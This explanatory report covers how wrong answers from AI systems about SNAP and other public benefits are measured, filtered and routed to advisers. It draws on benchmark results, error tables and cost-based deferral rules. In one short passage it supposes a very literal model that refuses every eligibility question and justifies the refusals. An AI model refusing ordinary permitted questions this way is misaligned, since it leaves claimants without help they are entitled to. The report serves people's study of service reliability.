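# Detecting and rerouting the wrong answers of an AI system that answers questions about public benefits

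## Benefits questions and what a filter for wrong answers does

Public bodies, charities and companies have begun to use language models to answer questions about public benefits such as food assistance, health coverage and housing support. A language model is software that generates text one word or part of a word at a time, following statistical patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Benefits answering systems usually pair the model with a search of official documents so that replies can draw on the current rules, but some replies are still wrong. A filter is any step that determines whether an answer reaches the user or the question goes elsewhere, such as to an official page or a person who knows the rules.

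Dave Guarino of Propel, a company that builds products for people on food assistance, argued for such a step in the first part of *Building a SNAP LLM eval*, Propel's series on testing models on benefits questions. He imagined a system that gets 99 of 100 test questions right. He would feel confident using it for most policy questions, especially if its developers knew how to "consistently identify and filter the 1% failure cases". The 1% was hypothetical. On the 25 sample questions that Propel released with the third part, the best models of early 2025 scored 80%.

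### Why benefits questions are hard

The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps) helped an average of 42.4 million people a month buy food in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2026). The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) oversees the programme, and the states decide who qualifies under federal rules that leave them many options.

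The limit on savings is one of the rules that vary. Federal law sets it at $3,000 in countable assets for most households, but a state can raise or waive that limit through an option called broad-based categorical eligibility. The state offers households a minor benefit, often just a brochure, paid for by a different federal fund, Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF). Households that qualify for that benefit then qualify for SNAP under the benefit's looser limits. The state table in USDA's *Broad-Based Categorical Eligibility* (2026) shows no asset limit in California, $5,000 in Texas and $25,000 in Nebraska. New York waives the limit for households that have earnings or pay for the care of a dependant, so two New Yorkers with the same savings can face different rules. Seven states do not use the option and apply the federal limit.

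Rules also change on fixed dates. USDA's *SNAP* (2026), a memorandum to state agencies, sets the amounts that took effect on 1 October 2026. It keeps the general asset limit at $3,000 and raises the limit for households with a member who is disabled or aged 60 or over from $4,500 to $4,750. The maximum benefit for one person rose from $298 to $306 a month. Guarino, writing in early 2025, used $292 as the correct answer to his sample test question, so a model that learned the rules from his post would be two updates behind.

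Congress can change the rules between these yearly updates, and official text can then be out of date. SNAP limits many adults who work less than 20 hours a week to three months of benefits in any three years. In July 2025 Congress removed the exemptions from that limit for veterans, homeless people and young people who had left foster care. In August 2026 USDA's public eligibility page still listed all three groups among those who might be exempt from the work rules, under a notice that the department was updating the page.

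The asset rules may change next. USDA has proposed to narrow broad-based categorical eligibility, and it estimates that 6.3 million people would lose benefits. The comment period ends on 10 December 2026, according to Texas Public Radio's *A proposed rule to cut 6 million people off SNAP* (2026). If USDA adopts the rule, it will not take full effect for about two years, according to Boston 25 News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance*.

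The remaining difficulty is getting the relevant facts about the household. SNAP treats people who buy food and cook together as one household and normally adds up their assets. Spouses count as one household even if they cook separately, as do parents and most children under 22. A housemate who shops and eats separately is usually not part of the household. Most pension savings are exempt from the asset total, and so is a federal tax refund for 12 months. People who ask about their eligibility seldom know which of these details matter, so they leave them out.

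### One question, from the user's words to the reply

As a quick check, Guarino has asked one model after another a version of the question "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get SNAP?" For a Texan, the answer is normally no, because $10,000 is above both the state and federal asset limits. For most Californians, savings don't matter and eligibility depends on income. California's gross income limit is twice the federal poverty level, or $2,660 a month for a person living alone. If the user doesn't name a state, a good reply explains that most states ignore savings but some don't, and asks where the user lives.

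Before the service opens, the operators of an answering system cut the official documents into short passages and index them. The index can store the words of each passage, or a list of numbers that represents its meaning, with similar numbers for passages on similar subjects. When a user asks a question, software compares it with the index and selects the few passages that match best, a step called retrieval. The software then puts those passages and the question in the model's input. The model generates a reply from that text and from patterns it learned in training, and the reply is just as fluent when the passages are the wrong ones.

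The system can mishandle the $10,000 question at each step. The question names no state, so the search has no basis for ranking the Texas line of USDA's table above the California line. USDA's eligibility page gives the $3,000 limit, then lists things that do not count, and then explains that many states allow more. If the operators' software splits the page between those paragraphs, the model may receive the limit without the exception. A search over the open web could return worse information. An unofficial page, SNAP Benefits Calculator's *Texas SNAP Eligibility Calculator 2026*, says that Texas has no asset test and an income ceiling of 200% of the poverty level, while USDA's table lists a $5,000 asset limit and a 165% income ceiling. More official text does not always help either. Guarino expects models to do better when given policy documents, but he notes that adding all the federal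 rules to a state manual might confuse a model and produce more errors.

Propel turned the question into a matched pair for its tests. The user has been out of work for two months, has no income and has $10,000 in the bank. She lives in Texas in one version and California in the other, and the model may reply only YES, NO or REFUSE. Both versions are needed because a model that always replied YES would pass the California one without taking asset limits into account. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro failed the Texas version, although the older Gemini 2.0 Flash passed it. Every OpenAI model in the trial answered the California version incorrectly or refused, while the Anthropic and Google models passed it. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and one pair of questions cannot establish an error rate, but the results show that a model's correct answer for one state is poor evidence that it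 will answer correctly for another.

### Kinds of failure

Here, an answer counts as a failure if it would mislead the person who asked, even if it is literally true. For example, "The SNAP asset limit is $3,000" agrees with federal policy but would needlessly discourage a Californian from applying. Guarino also applies this standard, requiring a good answer to include the fact that most applicants face no asset limit.

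Some wrong answers are false statements, such as the claim that Texas has no asset test. Others leave out a condition. Texas ignores the first $22,000 of one vehicle's value and counts the rest towards its $5,000 asset limit. A Texan with $4,000 in savings and a car worth $25,000 therefore has $7,000 in countable assets, but an answer that mentions only the $5,000 limit would lead her to think she qualifies. A system may also give an outdated rule, such as telling a veteran that he is exempt from the three-month limit because veterans were exempt until July 2025. Or it may give a rule from the wrong jurisdiction, such as telling someone in Nebraska with $10,000 about Texas's $5,000 limit.

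The last kind is a definite answer to a question that doesn't include enough facts to settle it. Propel asked models when a SNAP recipient who has just found a job must report the new income. The correct choice was "it depends", but two OpenAI models chose "immediately" and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models chose "after you have first received a paycheck". Propel then added that the user lives in California and that her income reporting threshold reads "N/A". With those facts, the correct answer was that she need not report the income until her next scheduled report or renewal. Only OpenAI's o1 got that version right.

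One answer can fail in several of these ways at once. The distinction is still useful, because a check that finds one kind of failure can miss another.

### Where a filter can act and where it can send the question

A filter can check the question before the model writes anything. If a user asks "I have $10,000 in the bank, can I get SNAP?", the filter detects that the question doesn't name the user's state and delays the answer until the user supplies it. This is the natural point to catch missing facts, but a filter here can't catch the model's wrong answers to complete questions.

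It can also use signals from the model itself. These include the probability that the model assigned to each word in the answer, a confidence figure that it gives when prompted, and the agreement among its answers when the software submits the same question several times. If ten runs of the Texas question give six noes and four yeses, the system has good reason to flag the answer as suspect. Ten identical answers are weaker evidence of correctness than they seem, because a model that learned the work rules from text written before July 2025 may wrongly answer all ten times that veterans are exempt.

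The filter can also compare the statements in the finished answer with official text. This check would catch the claim that Texas has no asset test, because USDA's table contradicts it. But the check is reliable only if the text is accurate and current. The Texas claim would pass if retrieval had supplied the unofficial calculator page, and the outdated answer about veterans would pass against USDA's own page of August 2026. A service can combine filters at all three points, but it will then flag more good answers.

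Once the filter flags a question, the system needs another way to handle it. It can ask a clarifying question ("Which state do you live in?") if one or two facts would settle the matter. Linking to an official page takes little effort, but it leaves the user to find and interpret the rule. The system can also use a rules calculator, which is conventional software with the rules written as formulas. For a household of three with $400 a month in net income, the calculator subtracts 30% of the income ($120) from the maximum benefit of $808 and always returns $688. It needs all the household's facts and constant upkeep, and it covers only the rules that someone has coded. Finally, the system can refer the user to a caseworker or adviser who helps people to claim, or to the state agency's eligibility worker, who decides the claim. Propel describes "contact your eligibility worker" as a safe fallback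 response.

A system can also abstain, or decline to answer, whether or not it passes the question on. Guarino points out how easily a system can abstain too much. A very literal model could refuse every question about eligibility, which would avoid misleading users but make the model useless to them. It could justify these refusals because eligibility depends on many facts that users do not give, and under federal regulations only state agency staff can determine it.

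### Counting a filter's errors

Four measures describe how well a filter works. In an invented example, a system drafts answers to 1,000 questions. Experts judge 900 of the answers correct and 100 to be failures, and the filter sorts them as follows.

| | Correct answers | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released to the user | 810 | 30 | 840 |
| Flagged | 90 | 70 | 160 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

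Coverage is the share of all questions for which the system releases an answer, here 840 of 1,000, or 84%. The released error rate is the share of released answers that are failures, here 30 of 840, or 3.6%, compared with 10% with no filter. The catch rate is the share of failures that the filter flags, here 70 of 100, or 70%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct answers that it flags, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Even with a false alarm rate that low, most of the flagged answers in the table (90 of 160) were correct, and that share grows as failures become rarer.

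No single measure is enough. For example, a filter that flags everything has a perfect catch rate but a coverage of zero. To measure the catch rate and the false alarm rate, someone must also judge the answers that the filter held back. If the filter acts before the model writes, the system must generate those answers just for the test. A live service that reviews only the answers it released can estimate its released error rate and its coverage, but not how many good answers it withheld.

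### What the errors cost a claimant

These measures count all failures equally, but some harm claimants more than others. On Propel's test question about the unemployed woman who lives alone, a false no does more harm than a false yes. If she lives in California and doesn't apply because the system wrongly tells her she is ineligible, she misses $306 a month, the maximum for one person with no income. SNAP pays only from the date of application, so if she learns the truth three months later, she has lost about $900 that she cannot claim back. Nobody is likely to correct the mistake, because no agency sees her case. If she lives in Texas and the system wrongly tells her she is eligible, she has to apply, attend an interview and wait up to 30 days before the state agency turns her down.

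Wrong answers about reporting rules can instead lead to overpayments. A recipient who must report a new job promptly but is told it can wait may keep receiving too much until the agency notices and asks for the money back. One of Propel's test questions comes from a client with a letter demanding repayment of about $3,000, nearly ten months of the maximum benefit for one person.

A claimant can miss a deadline because an answer leaves something out. Willison (2025), in *Exploring Promptfoo via Dave Guarino’s SNAP evals*, quotes a test question in which someone the agency turned down for having too high an income asks for "ALL" the options. To pass, the answer has to mention an appeal or a fair hearing, the formal review of a decision. The claimant has 90 days to request one. If an answer described the income limits accurately but didn't mention the hearing, the claimant could let the 90 days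 pass without requesting it.

False alarms make users wait longer for answers. A household with less than $100 in cash and savings and less than $150 in monthly income may qualify for benefits within seven days of applying. If a filter sends that household's simple question to an adviser who calls back the following week, the household waits as long for an answer as the fast-track procedure takes. Benefits run from the application date, so each day's delay in applying also reduces what the household receives. A service can avoid much of this loss by telling users to apply straight away when it passes their question on.

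## How often AI systems get benefits questions wrong, and on which topics

Guarino assumed, for the sake of argument, that a system would fail on 1% of questions. Tests on benefits questions have found much higher error rates, but they count errors in different ways, and their headline figures are easy to misread.

### A score of 77% and what it counts

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), by the model-evaluation company Vals AI, tests general-purpose language models on SNAP questions. Its 459 scenarios cover every US state, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Each has an opening question, such as whether a one-time work bonus affects eligibility in Indiana, and background facts, such as the size of the bonus. For each scenario, SNAP policy experts validated a list of points that a reliable answer should include. Vals AI reports an average of seven points per scenario, but its total of 2,931 gives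 an average of 6.4. The published scores come from a random subset of 230 scenarios.

In the main version of the test, the tested model can search the web and talk with a simulated client. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 plays the client and supplies the background facts when asked. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 then grades the conversation against the experts' criteria.

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 led the 50 models on the leaderboard with 76.93%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.90%. The lowest score was 41.41%. Newer models do not always score higher than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored 56.6%, ten points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 took an average of 30 minutes per scenario, far longer than someone using a chat service would wait. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash took just over three minutes and scored 65.3%.

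These percentages are shares of criteria met, not of questions answered correctly. The June edition of Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) confuses the two in its summary, which equates a top score of 71.7% with incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time. Claude Opus 5 missed 23% of the criteria, or about one and a half per scenario. About three quarters of its answers would be complete if those misses were concentrated in as few answers as possible, but none would be complete if the misses were spread evenly across the scenarios.

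An answer can also miss some criteria without being misleading. In a sample conversation that Vals AI published, the client asks how long leftover benefits stay on an EBT card, the payment card for SNAP, after eligibility ends in Missouri. According to the experts' criteria, Missouri removes unused benefits 274 days after issuing them, even if the client has used the card since. The model found no Missouri source for this rule, so it described both methods that federal rules allow for removing benefits, gave the state's phone numbers and advised spending each deposit within about nine months. The answer met only three of the five criteria, but a client who followed it would not have lost any benefits under either method.

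An answer can also score well despite a serious error, because every criterion carries the same weight. An answer that meets five criteria but misses a sixth by telling an eligible person not to apply would score 83%. In a later edition, Vals AI hopes to classify questions by their stakes.

### An automated judge that had the answers

Claude Opus 4.7's grading also tests it as a filter for wrong answers, because both tasks require deciding whether each part of an answer is right. Vals AI compared the model's verdicts with those of SNAP experts on 124 criteria, using 20 answers, and reports 80.6% agreement, although the published counts add up to only 122.

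| | Experts passed | Experts failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 67 | 7 | 74 |
| Judge failed | 15 | 33 | 48 |
| Total | 82 | 40 | 122 |

The judge caught 33 of the 40 criteria that the experts marked as failed, a catch rate of 82.5%. It wrongly failed 15 of the 82 that the experts marked as passed, a false alarm rate of 18.3%. If the two missing criteria were failures that the judge passed, the catch rate would be 78.6%. With only 40 failures in the sample, the true catch rate could plausibly be between about 68% and 91%.

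False alarms add up when a filter checks an answer against several criteria. Suppose a filter flags any answer that seems to miss at least one of six criteria, and its errors are independent. If the chance of no false alarm on each criterion is 0.817, the filter would release only about 30% of fully correct answers (0.817⁶) and flag the other 70%.

A live filter would also have less information than the judge had. For the Missouri question, the judge's criteria included the 274-day rule, so it only had to check whether the answer contained it. A filter in a working service would have no such list and would have to find the rule, which the answering model had failed to do. The judge's catch rate is therefore closer to a best case for the judge model as a live filter than to a forecast. Three other models that Vals AI tried as judges agreed with the experts slightly less often, at 79% to 80%.

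The judge's mistakes also lower the scores on the leaderboard. A model that satisfied the experts on every criterion would still score only about 82%, because the judge would wrongly fail it on the other 18%. If *x* is the share of criteria that the experts would pass, the judge's score should be 0.817*x* + 0.175(1 − *x*). Claude Opus 5 scored 0.769, which means the experts would pass it on about 93% of the criteria.

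That estimate is uncertain because it applies error rates from 20 answers by GPT-5.5 to a different model. If the false alarm rate were 11%, which the sample cannot rule out, *x* would be 0.83. Even if *x* is 0.93, Claude Opus 5 would miss about one criterion for every two answers, so between 7% and nearly half of its answers could miss at least one. The best current model may be much more accurate than 77%, but this evidence does not support a failure rate near 1%.

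### UK questions: usually close, sometimes far off

*The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026) shows more clearly how errors are spread across answers. The researchers used a language model to write 22,066 questions and expected answers from 2,781 pages of GOV.UK, the UK government's website, with forum posts as a guide to how people phrase such questions. The questions cover 16 subjects, including benefits, tax and driving. The researchers tested 11 models without web search, most of them on 7,355 questions and the ChatGPT models on 500.

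A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, split each reply into single claims and checked which ones the expected answer supported. Precision is the share of the reply's claims that are supported. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of facts in the expected answer, capped at 1. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If a reply makes 12 claims, 6 of them supported, and the expected answer contains 8 facts, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.75 and the score is 0.6.

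ChatGPT 5.2 had a median score of 0.956 but a mean of only 0.810. The middle half of its scores spanned less than 0.1, so at least three quarters of its answers scored above 0.85. Given the low mean, the worst quarter must have averaged 0.47 or less. All the models had medians above their means, which Majithia and colleagues describe as a long tail. This pattern suits a filter well, because a small group of very poor answers should be easier to separate from the rest than small errors spread across all the answers.

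However, the scoring may overstate how well the models did. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest mean score without example answers in the prompt, 0.87, which requires a precision of roughly 0.77 or more. But its replies contained almost 17 more claims on average than the expected answers, which were only about 500 characters long. Expected answers that short are unlikely to support so many claims unless the claims repeated each other or the checker passed claims that the expected answers did not contain. Majithia and colleagues did find that the checker agreed strongly with human markers on a sample of 100 outputs.

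The models almost never abstained. Without example answers in the prompt, their abstention rates ranged from zero to 1.4%, and the software that detected abstentions wrongly reported one in about 0.7% of cases. The models had little reason to decline, since each question had a definite answer on a GOV.UK page. Even so, a service cannot count on an unmodified model to withhold its wrong answers. Asking for shorter answers didn't help either. In five of the six cases where example answers led a model to make fewer claims, its score fell.

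The Open Data Institute, the London research body that led the work, published some of the errors. One model told a person raising an orphaned child that Guardian's Allowance, which is meant for people in that position, was only for guardians of a child who had died. Another told a pregnant woman that she could get the Sure Start Maternity Grant in Scotland, where it is not offered. That model also gave a small charity a tax deadline without asking what legal form the charity took. Majithia and colleagues give no scores by subject, so it is unclear whether the models did better or worse on benefits questions than on the rest.

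### What follow-up questions and web search add

A question alone often lacks the facts that determine the answer, so Vals AI also tested 12 models under more restricted conditions. In some runs the model could send only one reply, and in some it had no web search. The table shows these models' average scores in both editions of the test.

| Condition | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, no search | 41.1% | 28.2% |
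| One reply, with search | 48.0% | 32.7% |
| Conversation, no search | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| Conversation, with search | 55.0% | 58.4% |

In the October figures, conversation alone adds 24.5 points and search alone adds 4.5. Vals AI concludes that the ability to ask follow-up questions matters far more than search. But in June, the gains were 7.6 and 6.9 points on a test set of the same size and make-up. Most of the change comes from much lower scores for single replies in October, so the benefit of conversation depends heavily on how the test treats an answer given without a conversation.

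Some of the gain may also have come from the simulated client's questions rather than from the model asking for missing facts. In the Missouri conversation, the client asked the follow-up questions. Its second message had five, including whether a balance check counts as using the card and how the state would send notice on a closed case. Each gave the model another chance to cover the experts' criteria. A worried claimant might not know to ask any of them. The test supports letting people continue the conversation, but it doesn't show how much a service would gain from a single clarifying question such as "Which state do you live in?"

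Web search raised most models' scores but lowered some, including that of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 57.2% in conversation without search and 53.8% with it. Kimi K2.6 ran about 58 searches per scenario and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 ran about 19 and scored 68.1%. All of these searches covered the open web. Vals AI did not test models that use a fixed collection of official documents, as many benefits services do, and leaves this for future research. Such a system could avoid bad web pages, but it would still lack the local procedures that agencies do not publish.

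### Whether the topic predicts a failure

If failures clustered in a few subjects, a service could send questions on those subjects to people and answer the rest itself. Vals AI's experts sorted the test questions by topic, and the models' average score varies widely from topic to topic. The table shows the topics with the highest and lowest average scores in October, the largest topics and a few others.

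| Topic | Questions | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certification periods (how long an approval lasts) | 2 | 66.7% | 86.1% |
| Student eligibility | 10 | 69.9% | 66.2% |
| Resources (savings and other assets) | 9 | 61.5% | 66.1% |
| EBT cards | 20 | 53.0% | 60.3% |
| Work requirements | 33 | 59.8% | 59.6% |
| Household composition | 22 | 53.2% | 55.1% |
| Income | 43 | 53.7% | 54.8% |
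| Citizenship and immigration status | 6 | 52.6% | 51.7% |
| Fraud | 6 | 45.2% | 41.5% |
| Denial | 3 | 38.9% | 41.2% |

Vals AI concludes that a question's topic predicts its difficulty far better than the stage of the claim does, because the topic scores span about 45 points. But the highest score is based on two questions and the lowest on three. The score for certification periods rose by 19 points between editions. The four topics with at least 20 questions each make up half the test, and their scores are within six points of each other. Denial and fraud came last in both editions, but each edition had only nine questions on them, so this is weak confirmation.

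Scores by stage of a claim are even closer together. The models scored between 56% and 61% on six of the seven stages, which run from the period before an application to the renewal of benefits. The exception was overpayments and fraud, at 41.5%, again on six questions. The three weakest of the 12 models did badly at the same stages as the three strongest, but scored lower. This suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the questions or the available sources. If so, having a second model check the first would help a service less than it might hope, since both may make mistakes at the same stages.

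The claimant's location also doesn't help much in predicting which answers will be wrong. In some states, counties run SNAP, and their offices have more freedom over procedure. The median score was 57.9% for those states and 59.9% for the others. Scores for individual states varied much more, but many states had only a few questions.

Vals AI's experts also found that models struggled when the answer depended on the practice of a local office, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. Models did worse on recent changes in the law, especially the new limits on immigrants' eligibility, and when several rules interacted, for example when household membership, deductions and a state's income limit all affected the result. Questions on the same topic can differ in these ways, so a topic's average score doesn't show which of its questions are difficult. One question about income may need a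 single published figure, while another requires the model to work out deductions for a self-employed parent.

Income was also a weak point in an older and cruder test. For the Digital Benefits Network's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, a Georgetown University team asked ChatGPT, Gemini and OpenAI's GPT-4o about SNAP and Medicaid in seven states. Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Questions that gave an income and asked whether the person qualified scored 3.8 for current, state-specific information, the lowest of seven question types. Scores for completeness were lower still, at 2.0 when the models were asked for all the eligibility criteria at once and 3.1 when they were asked about a single criterion.

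The models in that test are long out of date, but the Digital Benefits Network's finding that wrong answers often sounded as confident as correct ones is directly relevant to filtering. The team also found no consistent pattern by state or model. In most cases, its reviewers did not know which source the model had used, so they could not tell whether the model lacked the information or had relied on a bad web page.

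Topic averages can also go out of date quickly. In August and September 2025, Propel asked 44 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the question about $10,000 in savings. Propel's *AI Models Are Getting Dramatically Better at Complex Policy Questions* reports that early models, such as GPT-3.5, warned that the savings might disqualify the user. Models from mid-2024 mentioned that some states had dropped the savings limit, but were vague or gave old dollar amounts. The best models of 2025 listed the 13 states that Propel counts as having limits, and some added that $10,000 is still below Nebraska's limit.

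Propel tested only one question, so its results can show whether models improved but not how often they are wrong. Propel had also published posts about that question months earlier, and later models may have learned the answer from them. Still, a service that had used the 2024 results to reroute every question about assets would now be rerouting a topic on which models score above average.

The example also shows how hard it is to write a reliable answer key. Propel counts New York among the 37 states that apply no asset limit to most applicants, and GPT-5's answer treated savings as irrelevant in all 37. But New York's waiver excludes some households, so this answer, which Propel praises, could mislead an unemployed New Yorker who lives alone and has $10,000 in savings.

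### The same question from different people

Even a complete list of difficult topics would miss errors that depend on who is asking. Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) tested whether the way people write affects the answers they get in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*. Their benefits test had 100 yes-or-no questions, two for each of 50 US benefits. The correct answer was yes to one and no to the other, and every question included the facts needed to answer it.

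The researchers placed each question after a real conversation between a person and a language model. The 8,011 conversations came from 1,396 people whose age, gender, ethnicity and other characteristics were on record. The question never changed, so any difference between groups had to come from the earlier conversation. The researchers measured the probabilities that two models, Llama 3 and Qwen3, gave to "Yes" and "No".

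Both models were less likely to tell women and non-binary people than men that they were eligible, even though eligibility didn't depend on gender. The average effect was small. The researchers' charts show gender differences of at most two or three percentage points in the chance of a yes. Kearney and colleagues measured consistency, not accuracy, so the results don't show which group got more wrong answers. Some people may also have stated their gender outright in the earlier conversation, and the switch from that conversation to the question was often abrupt.

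For a filter, the finding matters most in borderline cases, where a small shift in probability can turn a yes into a no. A test with every question written in the same neutral style cannot detect this. To find out whether a filter protects all users equally, a service would need to test the same facts in the words of different people.

### What a filter by topic could gain

The October scores allow a rough estimate of how much routing by topic would help. The four lowest-scoring topics (denial, fraud, citizenship and the termination of benefits) account for 20 of the 230 questions, or 9%. If every question has the same number of criteria, those topics contain about 11% of the missed criteria. Routing them would reduce the share of criteria missed in the released answers only from 41% to 40%. If the service also routed income and household composition, the next two lowest, it would route 37%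 of all questions in total, and the answers it released would still miss 38% of the criteria.

Even these figures overstate the gain, because the same results were used to choose the topics and to measure the gain. The figures are also averages over 12 models. A single model could be much weaker on a few topics, although this is less likely because strong and weak models have similar profiles.

Topic is more useful for judging how much harm an error would do. A service could reasonably send questions about denials and overpayments to an adviser even if the model answered them as well as other questions. This kind of filter is inexpensive and needs no access to the model's internal workings. Its drawback is that it also sends advisers every simple question on those topics.

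The experts' observations suggest more precise rules. A service could keep a list of recently changed provisions and flag questions about them until someone has checked the model's answers against the new text. It could send questions about a local office's procedures to that office, since a search can't find unpublished rules. Questions that combine several rules are harder to recognise from their wording, because even a short one like "Do my savings count?" can involve several.

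Finding out which topics really are harder would take much larger tests. To reliably tell a topic with 60% correct answers from one with 50%, a tester needs nearly 400 marked questions on each, almost as many as Public Benefits Bench has in total. The questions also need to be kept out of models' training data. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues' *SNAP scenarios*, a question set from a study of caseworkers, has another 270 questions that its creators release only on request, in case models have already learned the public ones.

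## What a filter can achieve when errors are rare

A question's topic only weakly predicts whether the model will get it wrong, so a filter needs to estimate the chance of error for each answer. It also needs a rule for how high that chance must be before it reroutes the question. Engineers worked out such a rule for machines that read printed characters, decades before language models existed.

### The cost rule

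Chow (1957) gave weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and looked for the character-reading system with the lowest expected loss. Chow (1970) examined the tradeoff between accuracy and the share of cases the machine rejects. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives the general form of what researchers now call Chow's rule, which is to reject a case when the expected loss from answering is at least the loss from rejecting.

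Let *p* be the chance that an answer is wrong, *W* the loss from a wrong answer and *R* the loss from routing the question, including the adviser's time and the claimant's wait. The average loss is *pW* if the service releases the answer and *R* if it routes the question, provided the destination always gets it right. The service should therefore route when *pW* > *R*, or *p* > *R*/*W*.

Suppose a call with an adviser costs $18. A wrong "no" that delays a Californian's claim by three months costs her about $900, so the service should route her question to an adviser if the chance of that error is above 2%. A wrong "yes" that wastes $60 of a Texan's time justifies the call only if its chance is above 30%.

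Advisers make mistakes too, and trials have measured how often. If the destination is wrong with probability *q*, routing costs *R* + *qW*, and the service should route when *p* > *q* + *R*/*W*. With an adviser who is wrong 5% of the time, the two thresholds rise to 7% and 35%. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved that when asking the expert is free and all errors cost the same, the system should defer only if the model is at least as likely to be wrong as the expert. They add that the expert may have information that the model lacks. For example, an adviser can ask who shares the claimant's meals, which lowers *q* on questions with missing facts.

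The same calculation can be used to decide where to send a question. Suppose that linking to an official page costs $1 but 20% of users misread the page. For the $900 error, the page costs $181 on average (1 + 0.2 × 900) and the adviser $63, so the service should send the question to the adviser. For the $60 error, the page costs $13 and the adviser $21, so the service should link to the page.

Researchers have applied the rule to language models by scoring their answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 90%, a correct answer earns one point and a mistake loses nine. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also deducts *C* points for refusing a question that the model could have answered. If a wrong answer loses *L* points, the model should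 answer when its chance of being right is at least (*L* − *C*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9, that threshold is 90% if refusals carry no penalty (*C* = 0) and 70% if *C* = 2.

All these formulas assume that the filter's estimate of *p* is accurate. If answers with a stated 5% chance of error are wrong 15% of the time, a service with a 7% threshold will release answers that it should have routed. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong. It proposes a separate threshold for each class and reports better results on remote-sensing images. A benefits service could likewise set a stricter threshold for denials if experts found the model overconfident about them.

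### The error-coverage curve

The harm from a wrong answer, such as a missed appeal deadline, is often hard to quantify, but a service can still ask how many answers it would have to withhold to reach a given error rate. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies this trade-off between error and coverage.

To draw the curve, testers sort the answers in a labelled set by confidence score. They start at full coverage, where every answer is released and the error rate is that of the system without a filter. They then withhold the lowest-scoring answer, the next lowest and so on, recalculating the error rate among the remaining answers each time. The error rate falls as coverage shrinks if the score is informative, and stays flat if the score is random.

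Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, measured such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. The score was the network's largest output value. The network misclassified 6.46% of the validation images. The researchers used half of these images to choose thresholds for several target error rates, with a statistical guarantee for each, and tested the thresholds on the other half. The first two columns below give their test results. The other columns are calculated from those results, assuming the network also misclassified 6.46% of the test half.

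| Coverage | Error rate among accepted images | Errors caught | Rejections that were errors | Error rate with a perfect ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5% | 0% | – | 6.5% |
| 96.0% | 4.9% | 28% | 44% | 2.5% |
| 89.7% | 2.6% | 64% | 40% | 0% |
| 84.7% | 1.5% | 80% | 34% | 0% |
| 78.6% | 0.9% | 89% | 27% | 0% |

As the filter catches more errors, it rejects more correct answers for each additional error caught. Lowering coverage from 84.7% to 78.6% raised the catch rate from 80% to 89%, but only about one in 11 of the additional rejections was an error. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for some common types of classifier, guaranteeing no errors can require rejecting everything, even if the data contain no noise.

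A benefits service shouldn't expect the same curve, because its answers are free text about rules that change. The network assigned each image one of ten fixed labels, and its test images came from the same source as the images used to set the thresholds.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways a service can pick its point on the curve. It can fix the highest error rate it will accept and release as many answers as possible, or fix the coverage and make the error rate as low as possible. A charity whose advisers can take 50 calls a day has in effect fixed its coverage.

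The last column of the table is calculated from the ideal curve. If the system answers a share *a* of questions correctly, a perfect ranking releases no errors up to coverage *a*, and at any higher coverage *c* its error rate is 1 − *a*/*c*. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the gap between real and ideal curves to five causes. Some questions can't be settled from the input, such as one about savings that doesn't name a state. The model may also be too weak for the task, the score may rank answers badly, the labelled set may be too small, or conditions may have changed since the test.

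Adjusting the scores to match actual accuracy does little to close this gap. If a developer corrects an overconfident model by changing scores of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.90, 0.80 and 0.60, the answers keep the same ranking, so the filter still withholds them in the same order. In experiments on image and language tasks, Rabanser and Papernot found that a standard adjustment of this kind improved calibration but not the ranking. Calibration still matters for the cost rule, which depends on the true chance of error, but improving the curve requires a score that ranks the answers differently.

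### Why a better system makes each flag less informative

Suppose a filter catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, much like the image network at 85% coverage. If 100 of 1,000 answers are failures, it flags 80 of them and 90 of the 900 correct answers. The table shows what happens if the answering system improves and the filter's two rates stay the same.

| Failures per 1,000 answers | Flagged | Flags that are right | Failures released | Released error rate | Flags per failure caught |
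|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 170 | 47% | 20 | 2.4% | 2.1 |
| 50 | 135 | 30% | 10 | 1.2% | 3.4 |
| 10 | 107 | 7% | 2 | 0.2% | 13.4 |

Users benefit from the improvement, since the released error rate falls to 0.2%. But each flag is less likely to mark a wrong answer, because false alarms come from correct answers, and a better system gives more correct answers. Between the first and last rows, failures caught fall from 80 to 8 while false alarms rise from 90 to 99.

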